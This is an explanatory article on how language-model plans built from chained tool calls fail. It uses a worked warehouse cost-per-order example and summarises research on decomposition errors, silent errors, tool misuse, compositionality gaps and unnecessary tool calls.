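# Reliability of Language-Model Plans Made of Tool Calls

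## Plans made of tool calls

A language model can answer a complex question by splitting it into smaller problems and solving each with a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. A plan is the ordered set of tool calls that the model writes to do this. A step is one call with its arguments and its result. People usually call software that works through such calls to finish a task an agent, and they now use agents to look up records, book travel and move money.

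Later steps mostly use the results of earlier ones. A plan is therefore more fragile than a single call, because a correct step can still give a wrong result if it is given a wrong number.

### Tools, schemas and calls

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* defines a tool as functionality that the developer tells the model it has access to. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. When the developer supplies the tool, the model receives only the tool's description and results, so it cannot read the code to check whether, for example, a database tool includes cancelled orders in its order count.

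A tool's schema is its formal description. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard through which servers offer tools to language models, specifies that a schema includes a unique name, a description in ordinary language, the arguments with their types and, optionally, the form of the result. In one example, a weather tool takes a location as text and returns a temperature as a number, with a note that the unit is Celsius. Software can easily check that the temperature is a number. Checking the unit is harder because it appears only in the note. A server that reported 72 degrees Fahrenheit as 72 would still satisfy the schema.

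A tool call consists of the tool's name and values for its arguments. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes every call fit the tool's schema. This prevents errors such as a missing argument or text in place of a number, but a call can still contain the wrong value, such as the wrong city in a weather request.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has two warehouses, North and South, and a manager asks: "Which warehouse had the lower cost per order in October, and by how much?" The model has four tools. `total_cost` and `order_count` read a database and take a warehouse and a month. `divide` and `subtract` do arithmetic on two numbers. A correct plan has seven steps. (The month is October in every database call, and the table leaves it out to save space.)

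| Step | Call as the model writes it | Call as it runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `$1` | `total_cost(North)` | `total_cost(North)` | 84,000 |
| `$2` | `order_count(North)` | `order_count(North)` | 12,000 |
| `$3` | `divide($1,$2)` | `divide(84000,12000)` | 7.00 |
| `$4` | `total_cost(South)` | `total_cost(South)` | 90,000 |
| `$5` | `order_count(South)` | `order_count(South)` | 10,000 |
| `$6` | `divide($4,$5)` | `divide(90000,10000)` | 9.00 |
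| `$7` | `subtract($6,$3)` | `subtract(9.00,7.00)` | 2.00 |

Step `$7` subtracts North's figure from South's, so a positive result means North was cheaper. The result is 2.00, so the model can answer that North was cheaper by 2.00 per order. A plan ending in `subtract($3,$6)` would be just as good, but its result would be −2.00, and the model would have to interpret a negative result as meaning North was cheaper.

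### References and the dependency graph

A model that writes the whole plan at once does so before North's cost per order, 7.00, has been calculated, so it writes `$3` instead. This marker, called a reference, stands for the result of an earlier step. The program that runs the plan, the executor, stores each result as it arrives. Once it has the results of `$1` and `$2`, it replaces the markers in `divide($1,$2)` with 84,000 and 12,000 and sends the call. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024) note in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* that a simple queue can do this without a language model. The executor substitutes the results without checking whether they are correct.

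In other systems, the model itself copies results from one call to the next. In the Model Context Protocol's shopping cart example, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to repeat in every later call that adds an item. Those calls depend on the first one even though no marker appears, and the model can copy the identifier wrongly.

A plan can be drawn as a dependency graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. In the warehouse plan, arrows run from `$1` and `$2` to `$3`, from `$4` and `$5` to `$6`, and from `$3` and `$6` to `$7`. Steps can refer only to earlier steps, so the arrows never form a loop. The graph also shows how much of the written order matters. South's figures can come before North's, or at the same time, but `$3` must come after both `$1` and `$2`. Of the 5,040 ways to order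 the seven steps, 80 are consistent with all the arrows, and those 80 give the same answer.

The dependency depth of a plan is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step uses the result of the one before. Hasson and Berant (2021), in *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs*, give a rule for sorting steps into layers that also yields the depth:

layer of a step = 1 + the highest layer among the steps it refers to

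A step without references is in layer 1. The four database calls are therefore in layer 1, the two divisions in layer 2 and the subtraction in layer 3, so the plan has seven steps but a depth of three. Depth depends on the tools as well as the question. If the database had a `cost_per_order` tool, the plan for the same question would have three steps and a depth of two.

### Where the notation comes from

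Plans of this shape are older than the practice of giving tools to language models. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, introduced Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR), which writes a question as a numbered list of short steps. "How many states border Colorado?" becomes:

1. Return Colorado
2. Return border states of #1
3. Return the number of #2

A reference such as `#1` may point only to an earlier step, and the last step returns the answer. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting a set of things, filtering it, counting it or taking the difference of two numbers. Crowd workers wrote such decompositions for 83,978 questions about databases, images and texts, and a quality check found 97.4% of the decompositions correct. The neural network that Wolfson and colleagues trained on them scored 54% in a manual check. Decomposition was evidently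 hard for machines even when they didn't have to choose tools.

Wolfson and colleagues found that splitting a long phrase into several steps raises the chance of error when a reading model handles each step separately. They therefore added a coarser version of QDMR for questions answered this way, which keeps "return the birthdate of Jane" as a single step.

One of Hasson and Berant's examples resembles the warehouse question: "Which group from the census is smaller: Pacific islander or African American?" Its six steps find the census groups, select each of the two, get the size of each and return the lower. But QDMR steps are written in ordinary language, so "Return size of #2" doesn't specify which tool should find the size or what arguments it needs. A plan made of tool calls must specify both, so it can be run, but the model has more to get wrong.

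Plans for solving mathematical word problems use a more formal notation. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a problem from the MathQA dataset that asks for the radius of a circle covering half of a square poster with 3.4-foot sides. The solution is `square_area(3.4)`, `divide(#0,2)`, `divide(#1,const_pi)`, `sqrt(#2)`, which gives 1.3564 feet. Steps are numbered from zero, so `#1` refers to the second step, whereas in QDMR it refers to the first.

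Language models then began to write the plans themselves. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had a model write tokens such as `#E1` for evidence that tools would supply later. Kim and colleagues used `$1`, as in the warehouse plan. Basu and colleagues gave each call a label, so that `$var_1.result$` names both a step and one field of its output. Labels or numbers are necessary because a plan can call the same tool twice. In the warehouse plan, "the result of `total_cost`" could mean 84,000 or 90,000.

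### Four places where a plan can go wrong

An error in a plan can start in the decomposition, the tool, a reference or an intermediate result (the output of one step that a later step uses).

- In a wrong decomposition, the steps would not answer the question even if every one of them succeeded. A plan that subtracts North's total cost from South's gets 6,000 and never takes the number of orders into account.
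- A tool error is a call that does not fit its sub-problem, because the tool is missing, unsuitable or misused. Asking `total_cost` for September is a misuse.
- A wrong reference points to the wrong step, or to nothing. If `$6` is `divide($4,$2)`, it returns 7.50 and the final gap shrinks to 0.50.
- A wrong intermediate result comes from a call that was right as written. If the database returns 21,000 for `$2`, with two digits swapped, `$3` becomes 4.00 and the final gap 5.00.

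The plans that end in 6,000, 0.50 and 5.00 all still give North as the cheaper warehouse, so someone who checked only the name would accept all three.

A careful reader could find a wrong decomposition, tool or reference in the written plan before anything runs, but a wrong intermediate result appears only after a tool returns it. The categories overlap in one respect, since the 7.50 that comes from a wrong reference is also a wrong intermediate result for `$7`. It makes sense to classify an error by where it began, so the 7.50 counts as a reference error.

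Other papers classify these errors differently. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts wrong steps into six classes. Its hallucination class combines calls to nonexistent tools with references to nonexistent data, which the division above separates into tool errors and reference errors. It also counts a step that needs results not yet obtained as a logic error, which under the division above would usually be a decomposition in the wrong order. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) sorts wrong arguments by whether the value should have come from the user's question or an earlier call. Its models made substantially fewer errors on values from earlier calls than on values from the question. This difference is a good reason to separate misused tools from wrong references, even though both appear as a bad argument.

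### Errors that stop a run and errors that do not

Some errors produce a message, and the Model Context Protocol defines two kinds. A protocol error means the request itself is faulty, for example because it names an unknown tool. An execution error means the tool received the call but could not carry it out, for example because a departure date was in the past. The message for an execution error usually contains the information the model needs to try again.

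A silent error is a wrong step that runs without an error message, such as the call `divide($4,$2)`. Both arguments are valid numbers, the calculator divides them correctly, and the record of the run looks normal. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) use "silent" mainly for failures of the tool itself, such as when an object detector labels a tomato as an apple and gives the planner that comes after it wrong information. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of shopping agents, uses much the same definition, in which the output fits the schema and raises no exception but is wrong. For plans, it is more useful to include the model's own mistakes too. Sun and colleagues point out that a well-formed input with wrong content can also produce a wrong output that spreads to later steps.

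Models notice faults more often when a tool call returns an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, for a total of 1,920 trials with at most one inserted fault each. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared and a renamed argument. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a silently altered value.

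The 58.8% figure probably overstates how well the models did, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault. This was partly because the test environments produce genuine errors of their own. The six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

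An error message can appear at the wrong step. Suppose the database has lost South's October orders and `order_count(South)` returns 0 at `$5`. Zero is a valid number, so the run continues until `$6` tries to divide 90,000 by it and stops. The message points to `$6`, where nothing is wrong, although the error began at `$5`. If the database had returned 1,000 instead of 10,000, there would be no message, and the first visible symptom would be a final answer of 83.00.

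According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, while a wrong decision by an agent may surface only many steps later. Traditional programs can also fail late, as when a division by zero throws an exception long after the mistake that produced the zero. But a language model adds many more ways for a wrong value to look acceptable in the meantime.

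Researchers mostly use a counterfactual test to locate the origin of a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as decisive if correcting it would make the failed run succeed, and picks the earliest such step. In the warehouse plan, replacing the 0 at `$5` with 10,000 would make the run succeed. Replacing the failed division at `$6` with 9.00 would too, but `$5` comes earlier. *HPFA* (2026) makes the test more concrete by keeping everything before the suspect step, replacing that step, and regenerating everything after it. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps to separate the sources of an error from the steps that only pass it on. A dependency graph makes part of this easy. No arrow leads from `$1`, `$2` or `$3` to `$6`, so none of them can have caused the division by zero.

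The test works less well when a run contains two independent errors. If `$2` and `$5` are both wrong, correcting only one leaves the final answer wrong, so no single step is decisive. Human annotators have to use their judgement in such cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark of failed agent runs, told its annotators to choose one responsible agent and one mistaken step. If several agents had erred, annotators were to choose the most serious mistake, and the instructions allowed for some subjectivity.

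## Wrong decompositions: missing, misordered and unneeded steps

A decomposition is correct if right answers to all its sub-problems, combined according to the plan, give the right answer to the question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to plans that split a factual question into simpler ones.

A plan can fail the test by omitting a single step. One of Madhwal and colleagues' examples is "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" The plan lists the founding members, finds their capitals and picks the northernmost one. If every sub-answer is right, the last step returns Berlin, but the answer should be a country, so the plan is missing a step from Berlin back to Germany. Most readers would fill in that step without noticing, but a program that returned the last result as the answer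 would give Berlin.

### Four changes to the warehouse plan

The correct warehouse plan shows that North was cheaper by 2.00 per order. Each row below changes the decomposition, but every call still works. The second row assumes that there is also an `item_count` tool and that North shipped 42,000 items in October and South 60,000.

| Change | What the plan now does | Final result | Apparent answer |
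|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted steps | Subtracts total costs and never divides by orders | 6,000 | North cheaper by 6,000 |
| Wrong sub-problem | Uses `item_count` in place of `order_count` | −0.50 | South cheaper by 0.50 |
| Wrong order | Subtracts costs and order counts first, then divides 6,000 by −2,000 | −3.00 | South cheaper by 3.00 |
| Extra step | Also runs `subtract($4,$1)`, which no later step uses | 2.00 | North cheaper by 2.00 |

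Solving the wrong sub-problem is probably the hardest of these errors to spot. South was cheaper per item because its orders were larger (6 items on average, against 3.5 for North), but the manager asked about orders. Nothing in the calls or results shows that the plan answers a different question.

A plan's steps can be in the wrong order in two ways. If a step comes before one that it depends on, the executor has no result to fill in, and software can easily detect this. The plan in the table instead does the arithmetic in the wrong order, and it runs without an error. Subtracting first would have given the right answer if both warehouses had handled the same number of orders.

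The extra step doesn't affect the final result because no arrow leads from it to the final step, but it still uses a call and could stop the run if it produced an error. An extra step in the main chain is riskier. For example, rounding both costs per order to whole numbers changes nothing here, but it would turn 7.10 and 7.40 into a tie.

### How often plans are wrong, and what it costs

Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, write decompositions for 120 questions. They checked the decompositions by hand and judged 103 (85.8%) valid. In an automatic comparison with reference plans, the model's plans covered 86.9% of the reference steps and were about 8% longer on average. The manual figure is more informative, because a plan can differ from the reference and still be correct.

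Missing steps seem to reduce accuracy much more than unneeded ones. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models chemistry questions that required a chain of one to four facts. Each model could search up to five times and decided when to stop. On questions that the models could not answer from memory, accuracy was 77.9% when the searches found something on every fact in the chain and 49.2% when at least one was missing. Models were right 61.5% of the time when they stopped too early, 73.2% when they kept searching after they had enough evidence, and 74.2% when they stopped at a sensible point.

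These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a missing step. Harder questions probably have more missing facts, and a fact can be missing because a search failed rather than because the model never searched for it.

A decomposition can also be logically correct but unsuited to the tools. *Panini* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions from a structured memory of documents, lists imperfect decomposition as one of three recurring kinds of failure. Some sub-questions didn't match how the evidence was organised, and later searches followed the wrong chain.

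### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

A wrong answer does not prove that the decomposition was wrong. A model can answer every sub-problem correctly and still fail to put the answers together. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

compositionality gap = questions with both parts right but the whole wrong ÷ all questions with both parts right

Suppose a model can say who wrote each of 100 books and give each author's birth year. If it answers only 60 correctly when asked directly for the birth year of each book's author, its gap is 40%.

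Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, using GPT-3 models and questions that combined two facts about celebrities or other encyclopedic topics. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. Among Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did better. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

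A typical mistake is to stop before the last step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains of two facts. The models got 119 of 120 single-fact questions right, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark". This is like running a plan and returning the result of the second-to-last step.

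Some of the gap could come from unreliable knowledge, since a model that gets a fact right once may get it wrong the next time. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only questions where the model gave each fact consistently across several wordings and also answered each sub-question correctly. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and similarly reliable knowledge failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of these two-fact questions. Each figure comes from 25 questions or fewer, but the difference between 0% and 47% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The best model had been trained with rewards for correct answers, and the worst had been trained to imitate written reasoning.

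Models that can recall individual facts may still almost always fail to combine them when they must answer without writing out intermediate steps. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered up to 97% of questions about a single fact, such as someone's birthday, but about 1% of questions that combined facts, such as the birthday of that person's friend. Adding training texts that combined such facts raised accuracy on the combined questions to as much as 76% for people who appeared in those texts, but it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else.

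### What explicit steps leave to the model

Plans made of tool calls avoid much of this difficulty. In `divide($1,$2)`, the executor fills in both numbers, so the model doesn't have to work out North's total cost and use it in the same step. Writing out the steps also helps without tools. Yu and colleagues found that models failed to combine facts three to five times less often when they could reason in writing.

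But some failures remain even when the model has all the sub-answers. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answer two-step questions from two documents, sometimes in different languages. In some of the cases where it got the whole question wrong, it had answered both sub-questions correctly. The share of such cases was highest, at 18%, in tests entirely in Chinese, and reached at most 11% in tests with mixed languages. These are percentages of wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the gaps above.

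Meng and colleagues then took the model through these failures in three stages. It answered the first sub-question, used that answer in the second, and finally answered the whole question given both sub-answers. Its average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 7.16 to 39.77 out of 100. It's surprising that the score didn't rise much further, because the answer to the second sub-question was also the answer to the whole question, so the model only had to repeat it in the last stage.

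Yu and colleagues found a similar problem when they put all the necessary facts in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered every sub-question correctly for 36 of 165 questions, but got most of those 36 full questions wrong. The paper gives the failure rate as 88.9%, but its figures for the five question types add up to 28 failures, or 77.8%.

Searching for the facts doesn't remove the problem either. In Astaraki and colleagues' chemistry experiment, an average of 87.3% of wrong answers came after the model had retrieved the right evidence for the final answer. The figure was 58.6% on a stricter count that required the model to have retrieved every fact in the chain. Astaraki and colleagues call these composition failures, but their definition is broader than the compositionality gap because they did not test whether the models could answer each sub-question separately. Some models may simply have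 picked the wrong compound from a long set of passages. Explicit reasoning helped here too. When GPT-4o received exactly the right documents, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1% if the prompt told it to reason step by step.

Stronger models benefit less from an explicit plan. Madhwal and colleagues compared models' direct answers with the answers they gave when following a correct, manually checked plan. The models had no tools. On one set of questions, the plan raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 45.5% to 72.4%, but GPT-5.1's only from 84.6% to 87.8%. On a harder set, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 46.1% when it received the sub-questions one at a time, without seeing the original question. When GPT-5.1's direct answer disagreed with the one it gave after seeing the whole plan, both were wrong in 67% of cases. A correct plan can't supply facts the model doesn't know, which is a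 good reason to have tools carry out the steps.

Even with tools, the model usually has to turn the last result into an answer, as with the 2.00 in the warehouse plan. The plan could avoid this by ending with a tool that returns both the name of the cheaper warehouse and the difference. In general, it seems wise to leave as little of the final combination as possible to the model.

### How finely to split a question

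*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) argues that steps should be as small as possible because a model makes fewer errors per step when it can focus on one at a time. It also says that choosing what counts as a single step is critical.

The smallest steps aren't always best. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, compared several ways of dividing a value-added tax decision among agents. Two intermediate divisions reached 83.0% accuracy, while the coarsest reached 72.0% and the finest 77.0%. The coarsest tended to fail early, when deciding which jurisdiction applied. Finer splitting made the early decisions easier but left more findings to combine, and the finest division tended to fail later, when it had to combine them to decide whether the buyer rather than the seller should account for the tax.

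Splitting a simple question into sub-questions can make the answer worse. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to ask itself sub-questions about an image before answering. On 500 questions, the trained model corrected 69 of the original model's wrong answers but gave wrong answers to 42 questions that the original had got right. These losses were mostly on simple questions, such as the colour of an object. Often the model had the right idea in a sub-answer but reworded it in the final answer so that it no longer matched the expected answer. Some sub-questions were useless because they only paraphrased the original question.

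*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls the best size for a sub-task an open question, and notes that splitting a task very finely means repeatedly summarising progress. In plans made of tool calls, the available tools partly determine the best size. For example, if a reliable `cost_per_order` tool exists, there is little reason to fetch costs and orders separately.

### Plans that look good and plans that help

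People are poor at telling which of two reasonable plans will work better. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had language models write two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help more, then followed one of the two, picked at random, using a calculator or web search. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it helped people solve the question more accurately and quickly, after adjusting for each person's skill.

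The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. Six reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, did about as badly, choosing correctly 51% to 60% of the time. They did worse than guessing at predicting which plan would help a GPT-4o agent, with 35% to 43% correct. Training a model on such scores could therefore make its plans more appealing but no more useful.

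One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and her free throws and two-pointers per game, then asked for her average number of three-pointers per game. One plan worked with totals and divided by the number of games at the end, and the other divided first and worked with a single game. Both plans are correct because every total covers the same 15 games. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right, compared with everyone who followed the second.

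In another case, people had to find the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. They preferred a plan that did this in one search, but for one user that search led to an irrelevant page. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time. This would have been hard to predict from the plans alone, because the outcome depended on how the search engine handled the query.

The near-random results partly reflect the choice of plans. Balepur and colleagues had checked them all by hand, so most pairs contained two workable plans, and people might do better at rejecting a clearly wrong one. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent using the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly.

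## Missing, wrong and misused tools

A plan can divide a question correctly and still fail because one of its calls doesn't fit its sub-problem. This can happen in five main ways, most of which produce no error message. The table shows each one in the warehouse plan, where the correct result is that North was cheaper by 2.00 per order. The second row assumes that the database also has a `parcel_count` tool and that North sent its 12,000 orders in 14,000 parcels.

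| Error | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent tool | Calls `cost_per_order(North)`, which the database doesn't have | Error message |
| Wrong tool | Calls `parcel_count(North)` to get the number of orders | Silent: North's cost per order becomes 6.00 and the gap 3.00 |
| Bad argument | Asks `total_cost` for September | Silent, unless the value breaks the schema |
| Unneeded call | Calls `subtract(9.00,7.00)`, which the model could work out itself | Silent: the answer is right, at the price of an extra call |
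| Carrying on without a needed tool | `order_count` is missing, so the model assumes 10,000 orders at each warehouse | Silent: the gap becomes 0.60 |

Only a call to a nonexistent tool reliably produces an error message. A model that carries on without a tool it needs may or may not get one. If `order_count` is missing, a model that calls it anyway gets an error, while a model that uses `parcel_count` instead gets a plausible number.

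A wrong tool is easy to confuse with a wrong sub-problem, such as counting items when the manager asked about orders. If the model correctly identified the sub-problem as counting orders but called `parcel_count`, it chose the wrong tool, and a clearer tool description might have prevented the mistake. But a plan that consists only of calls doesn't record the sub-problems, so a reader often can't tell which error occurred.

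### Bad arguments taken from the question

An argument taken from the user's question can have the wrong value, unit or category. For example, a model filling in a medical calculator might copy the wrong blood pressure reading, enter a weight in pounds where the calculator expects kilograms, or choose "mild" from a list of options when the patient's record describes something moderate. Arguments taken from earlier results can be wrong in other ways.

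*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,268 patient cases with 77 such calculators. Some cases needed one calculator and others needed several. In 62 nested cases, one calculator used another's result as an input. The table shows the errors made by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a system that first shortlisted calculators.

| Error | Single | Multiple | Nested |
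|---|---|---|---|
| Right calculator not on the shortlist | 7 | 321 | 2 |
| Wrong selection from the shortlist | 0 | 460 | 2 |
| Too many calculators selected | 0 | 102 | 8 |
| Wrong value | 468 | 116 | 27 |
| Wrong unit | 75 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong category | 386 | 66 | 23 |
| Share of errors in arguments | 99% | 21% | 81% |

These counts are best read as rough proportions. Zhao and colleagues say the counts come from examining 50 failed cases by hand, but they add up to 2,118.

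The difference between the first two columns is probably due largely to how the questions were worded. Questions in the single-calculator cases named the calculator, so the model could get little wrong except the arguments. In the multiple-calculator cases, the question described a clinical goal, such as weighing a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding before treatment, and the model had to work out which calculators to use and how many. Zhao and colleagues' error counts suggest that the main difficulty in these cases shifts from filling in arguments to choosing tools, although they conclude the opposite.

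Calculators with more arguments were harder to use correctly. The final score was right 68.9% of the time for calculators with up to three arguments, 54.0% for those with four to seven, and 42.8% for those with eight or more. The system checked each argument's type, unit and permitted options, and compared the argument with the patient's record. Without these checks, accuracy on nested cases fell from 75.8% to 64.5%.

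Some wrong arguments did no harm. On single-calculator cases, gpt-oss-120b extracted arguments with only 53.6% accuracy but reached 80.2% accuracy on final scores. One likely reason is that many medical scores depend only on the range a value falls in, so a small error in a patient's age may not change the score.

### When a bad argument began as a wrong tool

A model that chooses the wrong tool will often fill in the wrong arguments too, so someone who looks only at the arguments may try to fix the wrong thing. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tried to trace such errors to their source. They gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, tasks that needed a single call to one of 16 tools. They then disturbed the tasks in four ways, each at three levels of severity.

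| What changed | Examples | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | An internal-looking code replaces `get_weather`; descriptions become vaguer; neighbouring tools look more alike | 91.8% |
| The user's request | Indirect wording, missing details, distractions, contradictions | 77.3% |
| Run-time behaviour | Timeouts, conflicting attempts, vague error messages | 68.8% |
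| The tool's output | Missing fields, outdated values, competing candidates | 45.5% |

Changes to the interface did the least damage. When they did cause a failure, it usually began with a wrong choice of tool (89.1% of cases). Failures after a change to the user's request also began this way in 89.9% of cases, which shows how much tool choice depends on the wording of the request.

The visible symptom differed from the original error in 35.2% of failures caused by interface changes and 10.8% of those caused by changes to the request. These percentages are upper bounds on how often a wrong choice of tool showed up as bad arguments, because they also include other mismatches, such as a wrong tool making the execution fail.

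Zheng and colleagues also checked whether this diagnosis was useful. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 30 tasks with altered requests and told it to reason step by step about the arguments. It solved 21 with or without the instruction, as expected if the real problem was the choice of tool. On 30 tasks with altered tool names, adding readable names next to the altered ones raised the number solved from 21 to all 30. The readable names largely undo the alteration, which makes this second result less impressive.

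Under the run-time changes, models had to decide whether a call had succeeded, whether to try again and which result to keep. They were good at recognising when to retry (94.9% correct on average) but worse at recovering the right final result (73.8%). A model can apparently respond correctly to an error message and still use the wrong part of the returned output.

### Why similar tools are harder than many tools

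One request in ToolRobustBench asks for the metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, "not just the time". The tools `calculate_route` and `estimate_travel_time` both take a starting point, a destination and a mode of transport, so a mistaken call to `estimate_travel_time` satisfies the schema and returns a sensible result. By contrast, a hundred additional tools for email and payroll would be easy to rule out because their descriptions don't fit the request.

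The number of tools that could plausibly do the job probably matters most. Having more tools also causes some trouble in itself, because their descriptions take up space in the prompt and the right one may be harder to find.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. In ToolRobustBench, average success was 93.0% with altered tool names, 92.7% with vaguer descriptions and about 90% when neighbouring tools looked more alike. Similarity was the hardest of the three interface changes by a small margin.

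The effect of the number of tools alone is less clear. In MedCalc-Pro, making the model choose from all 77 calculators instead of a shortlist lowered its tool-selection score from 99.6 to 79.7 out of 100 on single-calculator cases, but only from 60.0 to 55.6 on multiple-calculator cases. In a separate test on multiple-calculator cases, lengthening the shortlist from 8 to 64 calculators raised the score from 59.1 to 65.7, presumably because the longer list left out fewer of the right calculators and this mattered more than the added distraction. Larger collections also tend to contain more near-duplicates, so these tests can't fully separate the effect of number from that of similarity.

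Better evidence comes from attempts to teach models to decline. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of tool calling. Some of its prompts offer only tools that don't fit the request, and the model should call none of them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on a model trained to decline when the right tool was absent. This training didn't make it decline more often on the BFCL prompts, where a tool with a plausible name was always present. The model had apparently learned to notice when no tool looked right, which is easier than recognizing that a plausible tool is wrong. Training on such near misses raised the share of correct refusals from 75.0% to 89.6%, but this only returned the model to its level before any of the training.

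For the same reason, a tool's description should probably say how it differs from similar tools. For example, the description of `parcel_count` could state that an order sent in two parcels counts twice.

### Calls that the model doesn't need

An unneeded call rarely makes an answer wrong by itself, but it takes time, costs money and gives the model another chance to misuse a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark for studying such calls. Its easy tasks include adding 20 + 20 and naming the capital of France. The hard ones involve numbers in the trillions or invented facts found only in the tool's documents. Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

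By default, the models called tools on most tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could answer about three quarters of the benchmark's easy tasks without tools. Whether a call is unnecessary depends on the model as well as the question. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, made 864 calls on the same tasks, but it could answer only 37% of easy tasks without tools, so many of those calls were probably sensible.

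Asking Qwen3-14B to use fewer tools lowered its accuracy because it also dropped many calls that it needed. When the prompt said that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the model's calls on 2,250 tasks fell from 2,211 to 1,020, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%.

The models' internal activations contained information about which calls were necessary. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations, just before a model began to answer, whether it would fail without a tool. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then used its prediction to begin the model's answer with a sentence saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

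When2Tool also has 450 questions with three dependent steps each, such as computing *x* = 40 − 10, then *y* = *x* + 5, then *z* = *y* − 19. Using a tool for every step takes at least 1,350 calls in total. The table compares each model's default results with its results when the classifier guided it at the best setting for that model.

| Model | Default calls | Default accuracy | Guided calls | Guided accuracy |
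|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,180 | 21.2% | 85 | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,719 | 82.1% | 437 | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,503 | 87.5% | 996 | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,634 | 88.9% | 727 | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,005 | 40.2% | 1,361 | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 985 | 62.4% | 1,789 | 80.3% |

The larger Qwen3 models made many unnecessary calls. The Llama models made too few on these chains, even though Llama 3.3 70B overused tools on single-step tasks. Qwen3-1.7B became much more accurate when it almost stopped using tools. It did similarly well when prompted to reason first, so working through the steps in writing may have suited it better than managing a chain of calls.

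### When the needed tool is absent

Suppose `order_count` is missing from the warehouse database. The model can count the orders itself if another tool lists them individually, or it can ask the manager for the numbers. Otherwise it should say that it can't calculate the cost per order, and perhaps still report the total costs. Dividing by parcels instead would be reasonable only if the model made clear that it had done so.

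Benchmarks score such substitutes differently. *UniACE* (2026) gives credit for a valid workaround, a clear refusal, or a partial answer that explains its limits. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts a workaround for a missing capability as a failure to abstain. The difference matters less if the test's writers are right that the available tools can't achieve the goal, because any workaround is then unsound.

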